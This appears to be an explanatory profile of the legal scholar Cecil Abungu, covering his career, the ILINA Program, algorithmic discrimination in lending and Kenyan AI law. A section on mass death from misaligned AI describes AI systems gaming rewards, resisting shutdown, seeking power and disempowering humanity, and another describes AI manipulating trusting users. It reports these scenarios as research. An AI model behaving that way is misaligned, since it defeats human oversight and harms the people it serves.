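# Cecil Abungu on AI governance, catastrophic risk and the Global South

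## Who is Cecil Abungu, and what has he worked on?

Cecil Abungu is a Kenyan legal scholar who works on AI governance. He writes about two problems that researchers usually study separately: discrimination by automated decisions in developing countries, and the risk of a global catastrophe caused by far more capable AI. He also coordinates the ILINA Program, which trains young Africans to do research on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. He wrote much of his work with co-authors, who share credit for the arguments.

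Abungu earned his first law degree at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and a master's in law at Harvard, then began a doctorate at Cambridge. His current posts are hard to establish because his biographies are undated and inconsistent. The oldest seems to be *Cecil Abungu*, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre on threats to humanity's survival. It describes him as a CSER research affiliate, a lecturer at Strathmore and an adviser to the AI Futures Fellowship. It also links him to the Legal Priorities Project, which had become the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) by early 2024, so it was probably written no later than that.

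LawAI has published two versions of its biography *Cecil Abungu*. One still lists his CSER post. The other, which appears to be the newest, describes him as a research affiliate of LawAI, a doctoral student at Cambridge and the coordinator of ILINA, and doesn't mention CSER. Those three roles are the safest to attribute to him. He may still be affiliated with CSER and may still teach at Strathmore, but the evidence for both is older.

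His research interests changed over the same period. All three biographies list algorithmic discrimination and the role of developing countries in governing AI. The newest drops traditional African thought on the long-term future and adds legal liability for harm caused by very capable AI.

### The vocabulary of his work

Abungu's 2022 article is about algorithmic discrimination in developing countries. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated decision unlawfully disadvantages a protected group, such as an ethnic group or a sex. For example, a lender's software might turn down applicants from one ethnic group more often without good reason. A regulator can check such a system before anyone uses it (ex ante scrutiny) or examine its decisions afterwards (ex post scrutiny).

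The rest of his terms come mostly from research on catastrophe. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human wellbeing across the world. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists care especially about existential risks because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. A global catastrophe would also hurt many people alive now, so people who aren't longtermists have reason to worry about it too.

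One way AI could cause a catastrophe is through misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human values or intentions. Developers try to prevent this partly by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change how it behaves. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge which of a model's answers are better and developers train the model on those judgements.

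Abungu and his co-authors define "highly capable AI" differently in their 2023 and 2024 papers, but the definitions share the idea of future AI that matches or surpasses people at important tasks and can plan and act by itself. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a guide for applicants, defines the term as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "in almost all cognitive tasks". This definition requires broad ability but not independent action, so it would include a system that answered every question better than any expert but never did anything unprompted. People could still misuse such a system, but it would be a poor example of misalignment, which requires something that pursues goals.

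"Global South" usually means the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Abungu's 2023 paper includes Singapore, but his 2024 paper does not. ILINA Program's 2025 guide also uses a narrower definition, excluding China and the "Asian Tigers" (normally Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan). The difference matters for any argument about influence because Singapore is rich and has a well-staffed government, so showing that it could affect how companies build AI does little to show that Kenya could. ILINA concedes that even the narrower group is a generalisation, but defends it by citing shared social and economic conditions. It also accepts projects on one region or on a single influential country such as India.

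### The Legal Priorities Project and LawAI

Abungu was an early recruit to the Legal Priorities Project, whose name comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Legal priorities researchers apply the same question to legal scholarship. Before choosing a topic, they ask which legal problems matter most and which of those other scholars neglect.

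LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* traces the organisation to Harvard Law School in 2019, where Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launched the project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. *Institute for Law and AI*, an entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, dates the founding to 2020 and the idea to 2018, in a student group at the law school. Both are roughly right if the founders started in late 2019 and went public the following year, as the project itself said.

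Abungu joined the Legal Priorities Project before its official launch. The project accepted six of 72 applicants to its first summer research fellowship in 2020, according to its March 2023 account of its training programmes. Fellows usually spent eight to ten weeks doing research under a more senior scholar, and in the early years most worked on a topic they had proposed themselves. Abungu then became a research affiliate and won grants to continue his work on longtermism.

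Abungu had a small part in the project's founding document, *Legal Priorities Research* (2021). He is not one of its ten authors, but he is one of thirty people they thank by name for comments, feedback and support. In the document, Winter, Schuett and colleagues argued that choosing carefully among causes is important in legal research and that legal scholars neglect it. They picked four areas to concentrate on: artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, the design of institutions, and "meta-research" (research about research). They listed space governance and animal law for further work.

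The Legal Priorities Project was small. In its review of 2022, it reported the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers, spending of about $1.1 million and seven peer-reviewed papers accepted for publication. None of the academic papers it listed for that year is by Abungu, which fits the role of an affiliate who does his own research elsewhere.

He did teach that year in its flagship course, the Legal Priorities Summer Institute, which brought 35 students and early-career professionals, chosen from 473 applicants, to Oxford for a week. The participants came from eighteen countries, and 85% of the applicants had little or no earlier exposure to longtermism. Abungu's talk was called "Reflections on Longtermist AI Governance Research from a Global South Perspective". One participant later wrote anonymously about meeting others from the Global South and resolving with them to bring their perspectives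 to international debates, though it is unclear whether Abungu's talk contributed to this.

By then the organisation was already turning towards AI. It told supporters that AI risk would become more central to its research in 2023, and it first posted on the EA Forum as LawAI in February 2024. LawAI says it made the change because it believed that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time and that rigorous legal research on it was scarce. It dropped pandemics and institutional design, which it had also explored. It now has separate teams for American policy, European Union law and longer-range legal ideas.

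Abungu also completed a fellowship project there under O'Keefe, now LawAI's director of research. LawAI's profile of him, *Cecil Abungu*, has only one sentence on the project. He looked at how to govern AI by addressing the core issues behind its safety, security and ethical risks together. People who work on discrimination and people who work on catastrophic risk often compete for the same political attention, but if their problems share causes, a single rule might address both. Opacity is one plausible shared cause, though LawAI does not record which causes Abungu settled on. Developers who cannot explain why a model produces its outputs will struggle to rule out either ethnic bias in a loan decision or dangerous behaviour.

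### The ILINA Program

ILINA seems to have begun in 2022. When it invited applications for summer 2024, it had run a seminar and a fellowship for the previous two years (ILINA Program, 2024). It described its purpose as finding talented people from across Africa to work on large and neglected problems.

Abungu very probably founded ILINA, though there is less direct evidence than one would expect. His biographies call him "Coordinator", and "founder" appears only in a supporter's comment beneath a funding request. An early grant is better evidence. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $294,000 to Abungu personally to organise a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for advanced undergraduates and recent graduates across English-speaking Africa. The Legal Priorities Project also credits him with organising a fellowship for African students. Neither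 organisation uses the name ILINA, but it is hard to see what else they could mean. He may have had co-founders.

The 2024 edition had two stages. The first was a twelve-week seminar that introduced undergraduates to the subject, in person in Nairobi or online. Fellows, who were recent graduates considering a research career, attended the same seminar and then worked on their own project with a mentor for at least 20 hours a week from September to late November. Each fellow received $3,500 and could choose AI governance, technical AI alignment, animal welfare, or pandemics and other biological risks.

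ILINA has since narrowed its focus to AI, much as the Legal Priorities Project did. On *ilinaprogram.org*, it now describes its work as helping Africans to "learn, conduct research and take action on AI safety". The fellowship has also become more ambitious. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a request on the crowdfunding site Manifund that apparently came after the 2024 call, the programme sought $12,000 per fellow plus travel money, to match what other fellowships on existential risk from AI pay. The request won at least some funding, since Abungu asked in the comments how to send the money to ILINA's fiscal sponsor, the charity that receives grants on its behalf.

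A larger sum went to ILINA in 2025 through that sponsor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), evaluators recommended $369,000 for ILINA from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, including $210,000 that the fund had awarded before the round was over. ILINA's total was about 1% of the $34.33 million in the round. It was roughly half of what the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a much better-known research institute, received, and slightly more than the Singapore AI Safety Hub received. These donors already thought catastrophic risk was important, so their money is a sign of confidence in Abungu and his colleagues but little evidence of how much African governments or universities want this kind of research.

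ILINA's calls for applicants suggest how its research has developed. In 2025 it asked how to make Global South governments more concerned about existential risk from AI, and how those governments could push AI development towards safety. Abungu's 2024 and 2023 papers cover the same subjects. The governance topics for the fifth edition, which would fall in 2026 if editions are annual, are more practical. ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* notes that African policymakers increasingly see a need for AI policy, and it calls for work on what that policy should contain.

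There are seven areas in all. In one, ILINA wants to know how African and other governments should adapt the European Union's AI Act to their own capacity and safety goals if they copy it. Another is whistleblower protection. Existing laws often protect an employee who has a "reasonable belief" that something is wrong, a standard written with fraud or workplace accidents in mind. It is unclear how a court should apply it when the danger is a low-probability catastrophe and experts disagree. Applicants can also test how people might misuse AI systems, map harms specific to the Global South that would not occur without the most advanced models, or study the law on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement. The last area is existing legal doctrine, including who should pay when AI causes harm that was hard to predict.

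Some of ILINA's work has reached an international audience. Its website links to two articles at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, one on regional capacity for AI safety in Africa and the other on whether openly available AI makes African countries safer. It also links to two pieces at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, including Abungu's 2024 paper. In February 2025, Grace Chege, a junior research scholar at ILINA, represented Africa at a Brookings event on AI safety and the "global majority", alongside speakers for the Caribbean, Southeast Asia, Latin America and Oceania (Brookings, 2025).

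ILINA reported in 2024 that some of its alumni had gone on to GovAI's research fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme at Animal Advocacy Africa. Abungu advised the AI Futures Fellowship himself, so at least one of these programmes was within his own network. ILINA did not say how many people it had trained or how many had found such places, so it is hard to judge how well its programme works.

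### Main publications

- **2022:** *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Discrimination in Developing Countries*, a law journal article.
- **2023:** *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, a co-authored paper on the influence of Global South countries over the governance of catastrophic risk from AI.
- **2024:** *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a co-authored paper for CIGI.
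- **2025:** *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, published in August. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, number 25 authors from fourteen institutions. Abungu is the twenty-second, under the University of Cambridge, so the paper is weak evidence of his own particular views.

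## Can developing countries prevent and prove discrimination by algorithms?

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Discrimination in Developing Countries* (2021–2022), Abungu argued that most developing countries cannot yet prevent or prove discrimination by algorithms. He argued that the usual legal protections fail against algorithms everywhere, and that the best replacements depend on institutions that most developing countries lack. His account of algorithms draws mainly on American and European scholarship. The claim about institutions is his own, and it can be tested against later events in Kenya.

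### How discrimination gets in, and why the law misses it

A lender automating its decisions starts with records of past borrowers. One algorithm searches the records for a rule that links borrowers' characteristics to repayment, and another applies the rule to new applicants. Abungu finds that discrimination can enter during modelling, training or use. Many rules usually fit the same data, so designers must add assumptions about what makes a good rule, and those assumptions can be prejudiced. Past records may reflect unfair treatment, which the algorithm then learns. A system that works acceptably in one country can also misjudge people in another, which is a particular danger for countries that import their software.

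Most legal systems recognise two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group more than others, without good justification. A claimant normally has to link the characteristic, or a specific policy, to the bad outcome. This is very hard when a model combines many inputs in complicated ways, and harder still when the model keeps updating its own decision rule.

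Abungu thinks forbidding the lender to use ethnicity would achieve little, because a model can infer ethnicity from the rest of the data, and removing the obvious proxies leaves others. The ban can even widen disparities, because the model must then interpret every signal the same way for privileged and marginalised people. For example, having few bank transactions might suggest that a borrower in a city is unreliable, but not a borrower in a village without a bank. He also rejects a closed list of permitted inputs, which would make predictions less accurate. Correcting the training data in advance is no better, since the data may not be the only problem and nobody knows how a model will behave until it runs.

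Even if a claimant proves a disparity, the company can justify its system by pointing to efficiency or wider access to credit. In many legal systems, the claimant must then show that some alternative would serve the same aim with less harm. Here, that means proposing a better model without having seen the existing one.

### A lending example

The figures in this example are invented. A mobile lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups, A and B. It approves 600 from group A and 420 from group B without using ethnicity as an input.

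The setting is realistic. A University of Nairobi briefing, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027* (2026), describes Kenyan mobile lenders that use automated scores to decide in real time who gets credit and at what cost. Tala, a lender in Abungu's annex, said it ignored ethnicity, but it collected data on applicants' frequent contacts, movements and social media use.

A refused applicant from group B knows only that the app turned her down. She would need all 2,000 decisions and every applicant's ethnicity to discover the gap, and the lender may never have recorded ethnicity. She could guess it from surnames, but the lender would dispute her guesses.

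Suppose she gets the figures anyway. The approval rates are 60% for group A and 42% for group B, so group B's rate is 70% of group A's. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 80% is a warning sign. The gap is also about eight standard errors wide, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

She still has to explain the gap. To prove direct discrimination, she would need to show that the model reconstructs ethnicity from something like contacts or location, and for that she needs access to the model. Indirect discrimination is more promising, but the lender will reply that its model simply predicts repayment. It can show that 93% of the borrowers it approved repaid, in both groups. This sounds fair, but the same records fit two very different situations:

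| | Group A | Group B, if 700 would repay | Group B, if 490 would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 | 420 | 420 |
| Approved and repaid | 560 | 392 | 392 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 140 | 308 | 98 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 20% | 44% | 20% |

The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If 700 people in group B would have repaid, it is turning away good borrowers from that group at more than twice the rate for group A. If only 490 would have repaid, its error rate for good borrowers is the same in both groups, and the approval gap reflects a difference in repayment (which may itself have an unjust history). To tell these situations apart, the claimant needs independent data on both groups' finances, or an order that makes the lender try lending to a sample of people it would normally refuse. She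 must then propose a workable alternative model. Without a regulator's help, her case would probably stall before she learned that there was a gap.

Isaac Rutenberg, who directed Strathmore's centre for intellectual property and information technology law, responded to the paper at a colloquium on 11 May 2021 and thought Abungu was too gloomy about algorithms. According to Strathmore Law School's summary (2021), he said that discrimination by algorithms may happen on a larger scale than human discrimination, but it is not necessarily worse, just easier to identify. He added that pointing out discrimination is not the same as preventing it, and he wanted to know more about who writes the algorithms and what biases they bring from their context.

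The example partly supports Rutenberg, because 2,000 decisions by one model are easier to compare than 2,000 decisions by dozens of loan officers. But this helps only people who can get the records. In the published article, Abungu answers a similar argument by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who held that human decisions are more opaque than algorithmic ones. He accepts that there is some truth in this, but replies that the methods courts have built up for examining human decisions do not work on algorithms without modification, and that the larger scale of algorithmic decisions is itself a reason for concern.

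### The remedies and the institutions behind them

Reviewing a program before it is used works best when reviewers can read the code or obtain the training data. Computer scientists can then express a rule against discrimination as a property that the program must satisfy, or as a formula to test on the data. Regulators can also require developers to record what outcome they chose to predict, which inputs they used and how they trained the model. Abungu finds these methods useful but limited, because people disagree about how much bias counts as discrimination, and a program that passes inspection can still behave badly in a new environment.

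He has more hope for ex post scrutiny, some of which can happen before launch despite the name. The scholars Talia Gillis and Jann Spiess proposed a "discrimination stress test", in which a regulator runs a model on a hypothetical population and checks whether protected groups end up worse off. A 2017 toolkit called FairTest looks for suspicious correlations between a model's outputs and people's protected characteristics. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman would compare error rates across groups, much as the table above does. If an audit finds a problem, the developer can replace or adjust the model. Models that keep updating themselves are the hardest to audit, because an audit may be out of date by the time it ends. Abungu cites a count of more than 3,200 updates to Google's algorithm in 2018.

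All of this presupposes an institutional foundation with four parts:

- regular statistics on the disparities that protected groups face;
- transparency, in public records and about how companies build and train their systems;
- a capable public body that polices discrimination without waiting for a complaint;
- journalists and civil society groups that watch algorithms closely.

Reviewers cannot assess an algorithm before it is used unless they have information about its design. Stress tests and comparisons of error rates can reveal a gap in a model's results, but they cannot establish whether the model has widened an existing gap without baseline statistics. A public body needs to carry out both kinds of scrutiny because victims rarely know what happened to them, judges wait for cases to be brought, and legislatures lack the staff for repeated investigations.

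Watchdogs find cases that officials miss. In Britain, lawyers visiting a visa centre came across a tool that sorted applications. The non-profit Foxglove and a migrants' rights group sued, relying on government disclosures and existing statistics, and the Home Office dropped the tool before the court ruled. In the United States, the news organisation ProPublica used public records to study an algorithm's scores for about 10,000 criminal defendants. These organisations were skilled, but they would have achieved much less in a country that kept no statistics or ignored requests for records.

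### How strong is the evidence from the five countries?

The annex to Abungu's article covers Kenya, India, Nigeria, South Africa and the Philippines. It lists automated credit scoring in every country except South Africa, where its example is a policing system. Indian police also used predictive software, and more than 10,000 schools in Andhra Pradesh used an algorithm to predict which pupils would drop out. Kenya's government planned to allocate new housing by algorithm.

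All five countries prohibit discrimination and have a human rights commission or similar body. Abungu found no evidence that any of these bodies proactively polices discrimination, and he found no executive agency with a significant role in doing so. He also found no non-government group in these countries that paid special attention to algorithmic decisions. Each country has rules on access to information, but officials often ignore requests. Kenyan offices, for instance, often miss their 21-day deadline.

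The details vary more than his summary suggests. South Africa's Equality Courts accept cases brought by commissions or in the public interest, so enforcement there does not depend entirely on victims. The Philippines publishes yearly figures on women and men and frequent analyses of ethnic inequality. India is missing from the table on statistics, and according to its entry on enforcement, the human rights commission investigates discrimination proactively. This contradicts the main text and is probably a typing error.

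Five countries are also a weak basis for a claim about "a vast majority" of the developing world. Abungu does not explain how he chose them or how he searched for watchdogs. He extends the finding to other countries because he expects them to have similar governance problems and social and economic conditions. That seems reasonable for poorer countries, whose regulators and statistics offices tend to be weaker still. It is less convincing for richer developing countries such as Brazil, which he did not examine.

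### What he would do instead

Abungu wants governments to treat discrimination as a public problem instead of leaving it mostly to victims, as they do now. The law could require statistics offices, and companies that use algorithms, to publish regular analyses of disparities. It might also require companies to disclose training data or decision rules, and to prove that they considered local conditions when designing a system. He would reconsider whether claimants in cases about algorithms should have to propose a less discriminatory alternative. Dropping that requirement would remove the last obstacle in the lending example, but none of the earlier ones.

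He would give enforcement to executive agencies, because human rights commissions rarely have enough money. This is his most doubtful proposal, because governments use these systems too, and an agency that answers to ministers may be reluctant to investigate its own government's housing scheme or police force. An independent regulator with a protected budget would avoid that problem, though poor countries may struggle to pay for one.

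### Kenya since the article

The annex omits an important Kenyan law, the Data Protection Act, which came into force in November 2019. The first Data Protection Commissioner took office a year later. Section 35 gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and lets them ask for a new decision. Kaaniru and Orero explain in *The Applications, Challenges and Regulation of Automated Decision-Making (ADM) in Africa* that Kenyan regulations also require an impact assessment for high-risk processing, which includes automated decisions. They count 40 African countries with data protection laws, and about 36 of these countries have laws that cover automated decisions. Developing countries therefore have more law to work with than the article implies.

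That law would not help the refused borrower much. Genga's (2025) review of the adequacy of Kenya's and South Africa's data protection laws for disabled people found that Kenya requires companies to tell people about an automated decision but not to explain it. South Africa requires an explanation of the logic but no notice, so people may not know to ask for one. Kenya's right also has exceptions for consent and for decisions necessary for a contract, and a lender would probably invoke both. A lender that wants to check its own decisions for ethnic bias needs data on ethnicity, but the Kenyan Act has no explicit exception for audits. No court in either country had tested these provisions when Genga wrote.

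Kenya also has other routes for challenging discrimination by algorithms. The Data Protection Commissioner's office can impose penalties, and discriminatory credit scoring may also breach the Consumer Protection Act, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a legal guide. Kenya's High Court has suspended automatic traffic fines, in a ruling that JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* describes as a defence of due process. Ethnic bias in a credit score is harder to prove than a missing right to a hearing, which is visible in the rules themselves, because the bias shows up only in data about thousands of people. In a broader case, petitioners asked the court to halt all "high-risk" AI systems. The judge declined to issue an interim order without hearing the other side, citing the order's wide reach, and set a hearing for 19 February 2026, according to Nation's *Case seeking to compel State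 to develop AI framework certified urgent*.

Kenya also has watchdogs now, or at least researchers who could support them, such as Kaaniru and Orero, who work at the centre that Rutenberg directed. They complained that they had only limited, anecdotal information on actual systems because governments and companies do not publish it. This supports Abungu's view that watchdogs need transparency to be effective.

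Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill of 2026 would have supplied much of what he asked for. It treated finance as a high-risk sector. According to Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), lenders would have had to assess risks and human rights impacts before deployment and disclose what they had done to reduce bias. A new AI Commissioner could have inspected systems and records, including training data, according to TechCabal's *Kenya's AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026). With those powers, a regulator could have obtained the lender's 2,000 decisions. Oddly, the maximum fine was higher for skipping a risk assessment (five million shillings) than for breaching the ethical guidelines in a way that caused discrimination (one million). The main provisions also did not require regular statistics on disparities or ease the claimant's burden of proof.

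The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reported the committee's view that heavy penalties and compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. By 4 December the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill, saying legislation should wait for a national policy, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*.

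There is a reasonable case for waiting to pass a law. Onunga (2026), in *Bridging global and local influences*, warned that legislating too early could lock in the wrong institutions, and found that Kenya doesn't have enough technical auditors, testing facilities or well-funded regulators. But the draft policy also has weaknesses. Kambua (2026), in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*, pointed out that it promises a separate AI law without mentioning the bill already before the Senate. CIPESA, a regional group working on internet policy, also questioned the independence of the policy's proposed AI Council and asked for it to have explicit powers to audit systems and demand information.

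Kenya's experience mostly supports Abungu's thesis, although the committee's stated reason for rejecting the bill was the cost to business, not a lack of capacity. Abungu had noted that poorer countries readily accept the argument that useful tools should operate freely because their benefits outweigh their harms. He objected that this reasoning considers only the overall effect on people, and a lender can widen access to credit overall while leaving a marginalised community further behind.

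## Why should African and other Global South countries care about the most capable AI?

Abungu has tried to persuade poorer countries to worry about AI that nobody had built when he wrote. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argue that such AI would harm these countries especially badly because it would worsen weaknesses they already have. Abungu was joint lead author with Marie Victoire Iradukunda, a master's student at Harvard Law School who had been a research fellow at ILINA.

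The authors pair each capability that experts expect AI to gain with a weakness common in the Global South, and work out what harm the two would do together. They name five weaknesses: fragile state institutions, economies that depend on exporting the products of cheap labour, recurring armed conflict, high trust in technology, and cultures with little global influence. They describe six risks, one for each weakness plus mass death from misaligned AI, which would also affect countries with strong institutions.

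The 2024 paper defines "highly capable AI" as AI that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. The authors expected such systems within five to ten years if developers kept adding data and computing power. Their example of early autonomy, an agent that ordered a pizza through a text-to-voice converter, soon became outdated. They accept that existing AI could already cause some version of these harms, so much of the argument is about how much greater the harms from highly capable AI would be.

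### Lost work and lost income

Many poorer countries earn money by selling cheap labour to richer ones, in factories, call centres and software offices. AI threatens this income because a company that can automate a task no longer gains from sending it somewhere with low wages. Abungu and colleagues expect online work such as IT services and telemarketing to be automated first. If robots then improve enough, factories could move back to rich countries too. Poorer countries would earn less from exports, while most of the gains from AI would go to the countries that build it.

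Suppose, using invented figures, that an American company would pay a call handler $30,000 a year at home and $6,000 in Nairobi. Software that does the job for $10,000 a year would replace the American worker but not the Kenyan one, whose job is at risk only once the price falls below $6,000. Low wages therefore delay the predicted harm, which depends on AI becoming cheaper than the cheapest people who can do the work.

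The theory is respectable and comes largely from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. The paper adds press reports about outsourcing and India's technology sector. But it offers forecasts of exposure, not counts of jobs lost, and the forecasts fit some countries better than others. A country that mainly exports copper, for example, would not lose its customers in this way. The authors also shift partway through from assuming AI that does a variety of useful jobs to assuming AI that can perform every cognitive task a person can, which would be far more disruptive.

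Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) starts from the broader question of what holds developing countries back and whether AI eases or worsens those problems. A country short of doctors might gain from AI that can diagnose illness even while its call centres lose work. Abungu and colleagues say little about such gains.

Their claim about who will get the profits is better supported. According to Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, only 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022. It puts the price of an Nvidia A100, a chip used to train AI, at 75% of Kenya's GDP per person. That is probably too low, since these chips have usually sold for several times that amount. People can use AI over the internet without such chips, but building a competitive AI industry without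 them is hard.

### War and repression

AI could make wars more frequent and more destructive. A government that sends machines instead of soldiers faces less anger at home over casualties. Automatic aiming would let unskilled fighters carry out attacks that once required training, and a small group with a drone swarm could do the damage of a much larger force. If automated systems misread an event, they might exchange several rounds of attacks before anyone intervened. Abungu and colleagues also warn of cyberattacks on essential infrastructure and of AI that gives step-by-step help with biological weapons.

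These dangers matter more where wars are common. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving states in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017, according to counts cited in the paper. Sceptics doubt that armies and militias in poor countries could get the most advanced weapons. The authors reply that foreign powers often supply them. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, face accusations of sending drones and other weapons to the warring sides in Sudan. Smugglers and sellers of civilian drones are other sources, and prices tend to fall.

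This reply is convincing about access, but a delivery of drones doesn't show that AI is being used on the battlefield, because a person can fly a drone remotely. The argument that machines make war politically easier also fits elected governments better than militias whose commanders don't answer to voters. Tombe and Kilungu support the general picture in *Priorities for Africa*, a 2026 policy brief, where they agree that AI is changing peace and security and that Africa is more exposed to its harms. But researchers would need figures that separate autonomous weapons from remotely piloted ones to show that AI is already making African wars deadlier.

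The argument about authoritarianism is better supported, because governments already use AI for surveillance and censorship. The paper cites reports that authorities in countries including Uganda and Zimbabwe have used it to monitor journalists, politicians and activists. More capable systems would make this cheaper. A government could leave AI agents running indefinitely to track dissidents, block what they publish and send them threats. The most worrying possibility is that obedient AI could replace the people a dictator depends on, including soldiers who might refuse to fire on crowds and generals who might stage coups.

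The authors think Global South countries are more exposed because many have recent experience of dictatorship, and their courts, regulators and civil society groups are often weak. About 25 of 45 African countries had gone through one-party or military rule by 1980. Yet the authors go too far in calling it "infinitely likely" that later leaders will feel emboldened to act as their predecessors did. As they acknowledge, many Global South countries have democratised since the 1970s. Safeguards are also stronger in some places than they imply, as Kenya's data protection law and its High Court's ruling on traffic fines show, though stopping a secret surveillance programme would be much harder.

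### Persuasion and culture

The argument about manipulation is the weakest of the six, at least in its claim about who is vulnerable, because the mechanism, though plausible, doesn't depend on where the user lives. An AI system that knows a user's history, speaks naturally and answers at once could come to seem like a friend, and people tend to take a friend's advice. The system might mislead them because its developer wanted it to, or because training rewarded whatever kept them engaged.

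Abungu and colleagues infer from surveys and literacy rates that the Global South is especially vulnerable. Surveys have found that people in developing countries trust AI, and technology in general, more than people in rich countries do. One of them found this in Brazil, China, India and South Africa, although the paper excludes China from the Global South. Adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa was 66% in 2020, compared with 89% worldwide. The paper's source for this comparison is the website of a safari company's foundation. They also cite research linking less education to greater belief in misinformation, but their main example is a pilot study of attitudes to COVID-19 measures in Britain.

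The claim of special susceptibility is still a guess, because none of this evidence measures whether AI persuades people more easily in Lagos than in London. People can trust a useful tool without believing everything it produces. People who can't read are also less likely to spend hours with a text chatbot, though voice assistants could change that. A direct test would give people in several countries the same conversation with a persuasive AI system and compare how much their beliefs changed.

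The evidence that AI favours some cultures over others is much stronger. Developers train language models on internet text, which over-represents some parts of the world. The paper cites research by Rohin Manvi and others, who found that models were biased against poorer places, including most of Africa. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adds the values of the people who give the feedback. Yan Tao and others found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than its predecessor, GPT-3, and attributed the change to RLHF.

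Abungu and colleagues predict that businesses and governments everywhere will adopt such systems and that users will gradually absorb Western norms from them, much as American television spread American ideas about relationships. They offer less evidence for this step of the argument. They also argue that fine-tuning on local data would do little to help, because it is very hard to change what a model has learned to treat as wrong. Their own evidence suggests otherwise. RLHF also takes place after a model's initial training, and if it made a model much more secular, feedback from Kenyans or Indonesians might shift its values too, though companies may not be willing to pay for that.

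The authors point out that a language can survive while its speakers' values lose influence, which is a good answer to people who say that AI protects cultures by preserving endangered languages.

### Mass death from misaligned AI

Misaligned AI could kill people without anyone intending it. Suppose a company rewards an AI system for reducing complaints. The system might improve the product, or it might disable the complaints page. Developers struggle to write a reward that rules out every such shortcut. In the paper's real example, a system won a game by exploiting glitches instead of playing well. The people who judge answers for RLHF also sometimes approve bad behaviour by mistake.

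A more capable system with a bad goal would have reason to resist shutdown, gather resources and seek power, because these help with almost any goal. Abungu and colleagues think it might eventually disempower humanity to prevent interference, or alter the Earth's environment to make computing faster. The small failures are well documented, but the argument that AI could cause mass death depends on further assumptions about what goals it will acquire, whether it could overcome human resistance, and whether developers will find a remedy in time.

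The authors rely mostly on other researchers to support these assumptions. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), Abungu, Malonza and Adan had simply asked readers to accept that catastrophe was plausible. Their brief reason for concern was that nobody could fully understand or guide how neural networks make decisions, even as the networks' capabilities became more human-like.

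This risk does not depend on any special weakness in the Global South. The 2024 paper adds that it would be particularly unfair if people in poor countries died because of a technology that rich countries built and mainly benefited from. Even so, a government might leave a worldwide danger to larger countries. The other five risks give it a reason to get involved that is more specific to its own country.

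The six risks do not all call for the same response. Making AI reliably obey its owners would reduce the risk from misalignment, but an obedient system could still replace call-centre workers, and it would serve a dictator better than an unreliable system would. Countries that want protection from all six have to care about who controls AI and who profits from it, as well as whether it does what its developers intended.

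### Duties to future people in African thought

Abungu and colleagues add that human extinction would conflict with the care for future generations found in the traditions of many ethnic communities in the Global South. If they are right, African governments have reasons to worry about extinction that don't depend on Western longtermism.

The paper's evidence is a footnote citing three pages of the 1955 edition of anthropologist Isaac Schapera's *A Handbook of Tswana Law and Custom*. The Tswana live mainly in Botswana and South Africa, so the citation is little evidence for a claim about "many" communities. Abungu's separate research on the subject, mentioned in LawAI's older biography, looked at the perspectives of several African communities.

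Anyone making this appeal has to address the claim by John Mbiti, a Kenyan philosopher and theologian, that African ways of thinking pay little attention to the distant future. If he was right, traditional concern for future generations may extend to one's grandchildren but not to people thousands of years from now.

Critics have demanded empirical evidence for John Mbiti's claim, which was mostly philosophical. Some have replied that Africans do have a concept of the future and at most lack discipline about time, but this is also a sweeping generalisation. *Revisiting John Mbiti's Suspicion of Futurity* (2026), a conference paper, partly defends him. It uses rites of passage from at least three parts of Africa as evidence for non-linear models of time, and presents these models as valuable in a period of climate crisis. People who don't picture time as a line running away from the present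 may pay little attention to a far-off date and still care about their descendants.

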